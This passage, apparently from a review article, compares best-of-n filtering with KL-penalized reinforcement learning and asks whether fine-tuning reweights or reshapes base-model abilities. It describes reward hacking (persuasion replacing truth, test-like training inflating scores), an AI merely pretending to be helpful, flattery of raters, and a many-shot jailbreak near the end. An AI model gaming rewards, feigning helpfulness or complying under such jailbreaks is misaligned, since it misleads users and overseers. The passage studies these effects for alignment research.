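P = aX₁ + cX₃

Raters reward P, but the developer wants T. The two are correlated because X₁ contributes to both. Their covariance is a²σ₁², and dividing it by the variance of P gives the slope of the line that predicts truth from persuasiveness:

mean of T when P is p = aμ₁ + bμ₂ + [ a²σ₁² / (a²σ₁² + c²σ₃²) ] × (p − aμ₁ − cμ₃)

Suppose the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the means are 1, 1 and 2, and the standard deviations are all 1. The base model then has a mean persuasiveness of 1.2 and a mean truth of 0.6. The standard deviation of P is 0.57, and the highest of eight normal draws is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-8 on persuasiveness raises mean P by 0.8, to 2.0. Because the slope is 0.5, mean T rises by half as much, to 1.0.

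If training can change only the shares, it maximizes mean persuasiveness, a + 2c, by setting c to 1. The trained model then uses only the persuasive part, so persuasiveness P averages 2, the same as under best-of-8, but truth T is always 0.

Truth falls throughout training if the shares follow the gradient. Moving share from the truth-only part to the purely persuasive part raises reward the most, so b drops to 0 first. At that point P is 1.6 and T is 0.4. Share then moves from the part that is both true and persuasive to the purely persuasive part, because the latter gives twice as much reward per unit of share.

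The example can also favour training. If the first part has a mean of 2 and the third a mean of 1, training puts all the weight on the first part, and truth and persuasiveness both average 2. Best-of-8 again reaches a persuasiveness of 2.0, but its mean truth is only 1.4.

### Correlating with reward and causing it

Marks concluded that training amplifies abilities according to how much they cause high reward, whereas filtering depends only on how they correlate with it. Best-of-8 picks responses in which the first and third parts both happened to perform better than usual, each by about 1. It gets extra truth from the first part whether or not there is an easier way to be persuasive. Training in this model cannot improve any part's performance, so it shifts toward the easiest way to be persuasive.

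In a more familiar example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so picking the longest of several ordinary answers would tend to pick an informative one. A model that learned to pad its answers would make them just as long without making them better.

To get this advantage, filtering needs many more samples than training. If the persuasive part had a mean of 5, the trained model would reach a persuasiveness of 5 in a single draw. Best-of-n would need roughly 260,000 draws to match it, although the selected responses would have a mean truth of 1.9. A developer who wants that much persuasiveness would probably train the model rather than filter its responses.

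### What the example assumes

Paul Christiano pointed out that Marks's model cannot represent the distribution that filtering produces. It cannot represent the tilted distribution either. With β = 0.4, tilting raises mean persuasiveness to 2.0 and mean truth to 1.0, much like best-of-8, and leaves the variances and the correlation unchanged. Matching those variances in Marks's model requires shares of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but these give a mean persuasiveness of 1.2 instead of 2.0, so no choice of shares gives the tilted distribution.

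The table compares these policies with the best shares under a KL penalty.

| Policy | Mean persuasiveness | Mean truth | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Best-of-8 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best shares, β = 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 1.48 |
| Best shares, β = 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 9.3 |
| Best shares, no penalty | 2.00 | 0 | Infinite |

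The model trained without a penalty is infinitely far from the base model because its truth is always exactly 0, a value that the base model's continuous distribution gives zero probability. Any positive β therefore rules it out. But a small β allows models very close to it. At β = 0.01, the best choice gives the persuasive part 98.8% of the weight and the first part the rest. Even at β = 0.1, training lowers truth below the base model's level, whereas a filter that reached the same persuasiveness would raise truth to 0.82. (A real language model gives every response some probability, so the KL would be finite, though it could be very large.)

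The result would change if training could improve the parts as well as mix them. Raising the means of the first and third parts by 1 each, with the shares unchanged, gives exactly the tilted distribution with β = 0.4. The result therefore depends on whether fine-tuning mainly chooses among abilities the model already has or can reshape them. Marks recognized that viewing a model as a collection of fixed abilities conflicts with viewing a neural network as a flexible function, and did not claim to know which view is more accurate.

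Marks was most uneasy about requiring the shares to add up to 1. If each share could rise to 1 independently, training would set a and c to 1 and have no reason to change b. Persuasiveness would average 3 and truth at least 1, no worse than under best-of-8. Christiano shared this concern because the requirement leads directly to the conclusion that training trades truth for persuasion while filtering improves both.

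Marks also doubted that the example explains the over-optimization that researchers observe. Best-of-n over-optimizes in practice too, but in this model expected truth rises linearly with persuasiveness, so stronger selection always increases it. The example does show that a KL penalty need not preserve a useful correlation when the network cannot represent the tilted distribution. Christiano thought that, with a penalty, this kind of mismatch could arise only from such a limit on the network. He thought the outcome without a penalty would depend on the details of gradient descent, although the two methods seemed quite similar in practice.

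### Moving the score without the quality

Erik Jenner gave a simpler example that doesn't divide the model into parts. Suppose score and quality are normally distributed with a positive correlation, say 0.6. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses raises the score by 3.24 standard deviations on average and quality by 1.94. Training could instead raise the mean score by 3.24 standard deviations without changing anything else, and then quality would not improve.

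The KL penalty favours the better of these outcomes, which keeps the correlation. Shifting only the score puts the policy 8.2 nats from the base model. The tilted distribution achieves the same mean score and the full gain in quality at a KL of only 5.3 nats, because the base model already produces high scores and high quality together. But the penalty cannot guarantee that the parameters will move toward the tilted distribution. Jenner imagined partly separate mechanisms for producing truth and for producing high ratings, of which training might strengthen only the second. Jenner became less sure of this after Chan asked about it, having overlooked the result that KL-penalized training is a form of Bayesian updating.

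Jenner also questioned whether filtering is as safe as it looks, because very strong filtering can break correlations too. For example, raters might give the highest approval to simple answers because they feel confident judging them, even if the simplest answers tend to be false. Filtering may seem safer only because it is impractical to filter hard enough to please raters as much as a trained model does. Chan similarly argued that reinforcement learning often finds sentences 30 nats or more from the base model, and that best-of-n with the corresponding 10¹³ draws would not be clearly safe either.

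davidad replied that some answers are probably both as popular with raters as possible and as useful as possible, so extreme selection need not sacrifice usefulness. But davidad also expected equally popular answers that are useless. A filter on approval would return the two kinds in the base model's proportions, so the existence of good ones isn't enough. Rohin Shah, another commenter, suggested that filtering might even suffer more at the extremes. Training can change how a model produces good scores, while a filter has to rely on ever more unusual samples.

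Later theory supports Shlegeris's view that the reward's errors matter more than the choice between these two idealized methods. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, which Thomas later co-wrote with Kwa and others, found that conditioning on high reward and KL-penalized optimization succeed or fail under similar assumptions about those errors. The results do not cover a trained model that fails to reach its optimum.

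### Comparing outputs with the same score

An experiment could answer this question for a particular model and reward. It would apply best-of-n and KL-penalized training to the same base model with the same proxy reward, adjust n and β until the mean proxy scores matched, and then measure true quality. The scores could still differ in spread, so a stricter test would compare trained and base responses that have the same prompt and the same score. If training only reweights by score, these responses should have the same average quality. Lower average quality in the trained responses would show that training has broken the correlation.

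Shlegeris pointed to the closest evidence then available, Gao and colleagues' comparison of proxy scores with "gold" scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, as davidad's argument predicts. But it later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n, which the argument does not predict. These runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective favored keeping the base model's correlations.

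davidad did not accept this as a test. The gold model stood in for raters' immediate judgements, and davidad's concern was the gap between those judgements and what a group of people would conclude after careful study. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation, since their setup leaves out cases where raters choose answers that only appear to do what they want.

Newer work covers only parts of the comparison. Aouad and colleagues found in 2026 that best-of-n and exponential tilting improve with preference data in nearly the same way. But they implemented tilting by reweighting stored base samples, which cannot change the quality of responses at a given score. They list policy training as a next step.

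The choice of reward model could also confound the comparison. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for best-of-n, no reward model beats a perfectly accurate one, meaning one that ranks all outputs correctly. In reinforcement learning, a perfectly accurate reward model can do worse than a less accurate one. A poor result from training therefore doesn't by itself show that training broke a correlation, and a fair experiment would try several reward models.

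Matching the methods' scores may also take too many samples. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) compared early and late checkpoints from reinforcement learning on writing programs that draw images, giving each checkpoint the same number of attempts. By extrapolation, the early checkpoint would catch up only when each had between a million and 100 million attempts. The early checkpoint would need fewer attempts to match a single response from the later one, but experiments may still have to compare the methods at modest scores, where davidad's concern is weakest.

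*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured both qualities in Marks's example, truth and persuasiveness. In this large study, language models tried to change the political opinions of people in the UK. The researchers trained a reward model to predict belief change, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two Llama 3.1 models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The helpful correlation in davidad's second step was therefore missing here or too weak to matter.

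Further evidence suggests that the false claims were mostly a by-product of selecting for persuasion, not a cause of it. Selected replies contained more factual claims, and the conditions in the study that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Telling the larger Llama model to use made-up information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 percentage points but did not make it significantly more persuasive. In such a case, filtering is at a disadvantage because it tends to keep the base model's correlations, and training that reinforced only the causes of persuasion might do better.

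Hackenburg and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, but persuasion did not increase significantly. This doesn't show that training preserves truth better than selection, because the conversations came from a range of models and the two methods reached different levels of persuasion. The researchers also did not use reinforcement learning, the kind of training davidad and Shlegeris were arguing about.

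## Whether trained assistants and reasoning models are reweighted base models

The dispute over truth and persuasion was partly about whether fine-tuning chooses among abilities a model already has or reshapes them. The same question arises for chat assistants and for reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The important questions are whether a simple rule gives the weights on the base model's outputs, and whether the trained model does anything the base model could not practically do.

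### A predictor of many writers

Pretraining text comes from scientists, novelists, forum users, computer programs and many other sources. To predict it well, a base model has to infer from the opening of a document what kind of source produced it, then continue as that source would. The pseudonymous writer janus and others set out the simulator view in 2022. On this view, a base model can imitate many writers but is not itself any particular one, and a prompt or further training selects among them.

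*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares such a model to a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into training text, including websites, scraping and filtering. A prompt conditions the model on the camera having recorded certain words. For example, a user can condition on a page that describes its author as a careful expert, but not on the author actually being one.

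### The conditioning hypothesis and its rival

Fine-tuning might impose conditions that are hard to write into a prompt, such as "the following text passes this check". Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this, so the trained model still predicts text, but under some condition. The rival hypothesis is that training produces some sort of agent, which chooses words for what they achieve. A conditioned predictor and an agent could give identical outputs on every training prompt and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones.

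The Bayesian derivation by Korbak and colleagues supports the conditioning hypothesis if training includes a KL penalty and reaches its optimum. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Interactions with other approaches* that even then, the developer may not know which condition the model has learned. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". A reward for images that people find beautiful could condition the model on a more beautiful world, on one rater's taste, or on a flatterer who wants that rater's approval.

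More data of the same kind does not distinguish a sincerely helpful author from one who only pretends if both are equally likely to produce it. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 30% to the sincere author, 5% to the pretender and 65% to a careless author. The sincere author and the pretender each pass a check 90% of the time, and the careless author passes 30% of the time. After ten passes in a row, the careless author's probability has fallen to about 0.003% and the pretender's has risen to 14%, but the sincere author is still six times as probable as the pretender. A filter also preserves the odds among passing responses, because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor.

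Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the developer make the condition explicit by asking people how probable it is that an output has some stated property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. Where this is impossible, a bounded reward at least limits how far the update can go.

### How practice departs from the derivation

There are several reasons to doubt that the derivation describes how early assistants were actually trained. Anthropic used a KL coefficient of 0.001 in one case, which amounts to updating on the same evidence 1,000 times. If the reward is the log-probability that a response is acceptable, this update multiplies the probability of a response with a 99% chance of being acceptable, relative to one with a 98% chance, by about 26,000. Developers also stopped training long before it converged, so the result depended on the path of training as well as the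 objective. The trained models often gave nearly the same answer every time, which a base model would not do under any natural condition.

Near-deterministic output does not by itself refute reweighting, because a tilted distribution with a tiny β is also nearly deterministic even when rewards differ only slightly. Loss of variety among equally rewarded answers is stronger evidence against it, because the tilted distribution keeps the base odds between those answers. GX-Chen and colleagues saw such a loss when their model settled on always answering 1 or always answering 2. Early stopping may matter less, because Hubinger and colleagues think it works much like a KL penalty in practice, although the proof does not cover it.

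Another method is closer to conditioning. The developer puts a human rating in front of each response, trains a model called a decision transformer to predict the combined text, and later supplies a high rating to get a good response. Bayes' rule gives the model's target distribution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its probability in the data times the probability that people would give it that rating. The method should preserve variety, and the developer can ask for a rating that is high but still common, much as a quantilizer avoids optimizing for the highest score.

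The drawback is that predicting text at every rating is harder than producing good text, so performance tends to be lower. The ratings still contain the raters' mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues add that a careless user could request a rating far above any in the data, which may require abilities the model doesn't have and makes the result hard to predict.

### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) restate the simulator view in terms of characters, or personas. In their formal statement, a language model learns a distribution over personas in pretraining, and each later training example is evidence about one character, the Assistant. Each example shifts probability toward personas that would have given the trained response and away from those that would have answered differently.

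A filter on answers to coding questions has no effect on any other prompt. But if training on coding examples reweights the model's distribution over who the Assistant is, rather than over responses, answers to other questions should change too. Researchers have observed this. Models they trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names claimed that the United States has 38 states. The same insecure code did not have this broad effect when the training prompts asked for it, presumably because it was then no longer a sign of malice.

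Studies of the models' internals support the same conclusion. Most features researchers find inside a trained assistant also exist in its base model. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were specific to the trained model.

They still consider the strict view, that fine-tuning is simply conditioning, somewhat too strong. In one test, the user's turn in a conversation said that a coin flip would decide between a problem about dice and a script for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued that turn with the outcome that led to the dice problem 88% of the time, and with the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, its pretrained model typically stayed near 50%. The Assistant's character doesn't affect how a fair coin lands, so a pure predictor should also have stayed near 50%. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's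 traits may carry over into other text, or that the trained model may have preferences of its own.

Other behaviour outside the chat format looks much more like a base model's. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the chat format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. So the evidence rules out a pure predictor, but it doesn't show that training has replaced the predictor with something else. Under the persona view, training can also teach new skills, such as a particular format for calling software tools, so the view doesn't settle how much training teaches reasoning models.

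### Why "within the base model's support" says little

A base model gives every string positive probability, so every possible response lies within its support, the set of responses with positive probability. Researchers sometimes describe a trained model's responses as lying within the base model's support, which is therefore true of any trained model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would produce a correct solution with enough attempts.

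Small changes per token can also add up to a large change in the whole response. Raising a token's probability from 50% to 66% gives a KL divergence of about 0.05 nats. If training shifts the next-token distribution by 0.05 nats on average, the distribution over 2,000-token responses is 100 nats from the base model's. Best-of-n would need an n of about 7 × 10⁴³ to reach that divergence. The total is the same if training leaves 98% of the tokens alone and shifts the other 40 by 2.5 nats each.

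A trained model can be 100 nats from its base model, however, without having learned anything difficult. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a filter can make it succeed every time at a KL of 4.6 nats. The other 95 nats could come from wording, such as a fixed opening phrase and a consistent preference for one paraphrase over another. So when the KL is large, selection can't practically reproduce the trained model's distribution over texts, but it might still match the model's accuracy.

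Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a better test based on "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Training elicits a capability if it makes an accessible behaviour more reliable, and creates one if it brings a new behaviour within reach. A solution that appears once in 1,000 attempts is accessible to someone who can make 256 attempts on each of many problems, since 256 attempts have a 23% chance of producing it. A solution that needs five steps, each with a probability of 1%, appears once in ten billion attempts. Li and Liu describe such behaviours as lying behind a barrier, which search or tools might help a model cross.

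Whether training has given a model new abilities or only reweighted what the base model could already do depends on how many samples the base model is allowed, so a claim about new abilities means little unless it specifies that number. This distinction is also different from the usual one between imitation and reinforcement. Supervised fine-tuning can add abilities if the examples come from a stronger model, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more reliable.

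### Coverage with many attempts

Yue and colleagues used coverage to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did.

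Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind each model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the base model, per token. The responses resembled the more probable part of the base model's output, and they conclude that the reasoning was already present in the base model. The check covered only two problems, and it averages over tokens, so a few improbable but decisive steps could go unnoticed among thousands of routine ones.

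The fall in coverage is consistent with training having added no new abilities, but it is evidence against training having reached the tilted distribution, because that distribution's coverage is never below the base model's. In one run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 attempts fell. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy similar but made coverage at 128 attempts much lower, which the theory also does not predict. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's recovered only part of the lost coverage.

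A model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had higher coverage than its base model throughout. This supports Li and Liu's point that where the training examples come from can matter more than whether the method counts as reinforcement learning.

### A few decisions, or a few hundred

Even an exact filter would leave most next-token distributions almost unchanged. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by a ratio: the chance of passing after that token divided by the chance of passing before it. Most tokens barely change the chance of passing, so their ratios are close to 1.

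Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, found a similar pattern in real models. They compared the next-token distributions of Qwen2.5-32B and two trained versions at each position in responses written by the trained versions. The distributions barely differed at more than 83% of positions with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, and at over 98% with a more conservative GRPO recipe. Supervised fine-tuning changed the distribution at many more positions. Where reinforcement learning made a large change, it mostly moved probability among tokens that were already plausible.

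These sparse changes account for much of the gain in accuracy. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside a version trained with GRPO on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Their hybrid method uses the trained model's token when the two models' most probable next tokens differ, and otherwise samples from the base model.

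| Method | Single-attempt accuracy | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain by borrowing about 4% of the tokens. The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so this comes to about 250 borrowed tokens each, and every borrowed token changes the text that the base model then continues. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

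The opening word alone gave about a third of the gain, perhaps because it leads the base model to write more carefully. Most of the rest depended on choosing the right word at the right place. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but inserting "Wait" by rule made the base model perform much worse. In a sample of successful responses to hard problems, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

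With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be chance, but its lead over the trained model was statistically significant. The trained model's token choices are therefore more useful than its own coverage suggests, and the gain in accuracy does not require the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. The hybrid uses two models at every step, so it is more a diagnostic tool than a practical method.

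### Sharpening is only one kind of reweighting

Some researchers attribute the gains from reinforcement learning to sharpening, which makes a model's most probable responses even more probable. One version raises each response's base probability to a power α greater than 1 and renormalizes, so the weights depend only on the base probabilities, not on correctness. In the four-response example with α = 4, the probability of A rises from 50% to 88% and the mean reward falls from 0.75 to 0.13. Sharpening helps only when the most probable responses also tend to be good.

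Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed this limit. On MATH-500, a fairly easy benchmark, approximate sampling from the sharpened distribution with α = 4 raised the small Qwen model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 13.3. The sampling brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two kinds of training directly by running the same reinforcement learning procedure with two rewards, the log-probability of a response under the starting model and the correctness of its answer. With the log-probability reward, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 58.3% on MATH-500 to 63.5% at its best checkpoint, then fell to 19.6%. With the correctness reward, it reached 66.9% and stayed there.

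The log-probability reward kept rising during the collapse, so optimization had not failed. Each extra token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so the most probable responses are often too short to contain any reasoning. Training with a fixed response length removed most of the problem.

Rewarding correctness also raised coverage for a 4-billion-parameter model on competition problems, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found. The reason for the disagreement is unclear because the two studies differ in their models, training data and numbers of attempts, and this model had already been instruction-tuned.

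Mittal and colleagues conclude that sharpening cannot explain all the benefits of task rewards. Their result is not evidence against reweighting in general, because tilting the base model by correctness is also a reweighting, and its weights contain information that the base probabilities lack.

### Two attempts against sixteen

*KARL* (2026), a report on a set of search agents from Databricks, makes a stronger claim that training adds new abilities. The agents query a document collection repeatedly before answering. Their training rule, derived directly from the tilted distribution, adjusts the model until β times each response's log-weight matches its reward minus a constant for the prompt. Each later round uses the previous round's model as the reference.

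Three rounds of training on writing reports about biomedical questions raised one agent's average score from 66.0 to 85.0. A single attempt by the trained agent scored as well as the best of eight from the starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, and its best of two beat the starting model's best of sixteen. Databricks argues that sharpening would raise the score for one attempt but leave the best score from many attempts largely unchanged.

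Sixteen attempts are too few for this test. If the trained agent were just the starting model with best-of-8 selection, one of its attempts would by definition match the starting model's best of eight, and its best of two would match the starting model's best of sixteen. Selection alone, with a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats from the starting model, would therefore come close to the published result. Telling the explanations apart would require sampling the starting model until its best score stopped improving.

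Databricks also tracked training questions that GLM 4.5 Air had failed in all sixteen attempts. After training on other questions, a second agent solved 37.2% of these at least once in sixteen attempts. This is better evidence that training expands the range of questions a model can solve, but some of the improvement would occur without training. A question with a 2% chance of success on each attempt has a 72% chance of failing sixteen times in a row, and then a 28% chance of at least one success in the next sixteen.

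The clearest sign of a transferable skill is in how agents summarize their history, which they have to do when it gets too long. When the second trained agent wrote the summaries for the untrained model, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 44% to 54%. Training had evidently improved summarizing in a way that helps even when another model does the searching, though the untrained model might occasionally have written equally good summaries itself.

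### Training without a KL penalty

KARL kept a KL penalty, but many training recipes omit it. Mittal and colleagues cite MiniMax-M1 and Magistral as examples of models trained without one, and DeepSeek-R1 and Cursor's Composer 2 as examples of models trained with one. Without the penalty, the objective itself has no term that favours policies near the base model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the base model. In experiments with language and robotics models, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning performed similarly on a new task, but reinforcement learning preserved more of the models' earlier abilities. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model, measured on the new task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*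 reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship, meaning that KL divergence accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting.

The four-response example shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose C and D pass, and the model has one adjustable score per response. Exact policy-gradient training raises C's score faster than D's because C is more common, so C ends with at least 75% of the probability. The final KL from the base model is between 1.61 and 1.90 nats, where 1.61 is the minimum for any policy that always passes. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that are all D would end at 3.00 nats. On-policy training stays closer to the base model because it reinforces what the model already tends to produce.

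A model can be close to its base in this sense and still lose variety. A model that always returns C has lost D completely, but this adds only 0.29 nats of KL. The total KL can also be large for long responses. The DAPO model that Meng and colleagues studied barely changed at more than 83% of positions, but the remaining positions in a 2,000-token response could number over 300.

### How far a trained character carries over

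Prompts outside the training set matter most for an assistant's character, because developers want it to behave well in situations they did not foresee. Pretraining text about AIs in general can affect how it behaves in those situations. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Tice and colleagues increased the share of pretraining text that described well-behaved AIs, and the assistant they later trained behaved better. More descriptions of malign AIs had the opposite effect. Trained caution can also appear outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no conversation around it, the model always changed the subject.

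The persona view is also compatible with training that has only narrow effects. Good conduct in one type of scenario is equally strong evidence for a generally decent character and for one that behaves well only in that type of scenario. As with the sincere author and the pretender, more examples of the same type would not change the odds that pretraining set between the two. Training on cases that resemble a test could therefore raise the test score without improving conduct elsewhere.

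A prompt can also override a trained character. In a many-shot jailbreak, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model then complies with one it would normally refuse. According to *the persona selection model*, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. The persona view can thus explain both why good conduct carries over and why it breaks down, but it does not let a developer predict which will happen. A prediction would require the base model's odds of the broad character relative to the narrow one, which the persona selection model does not provide.
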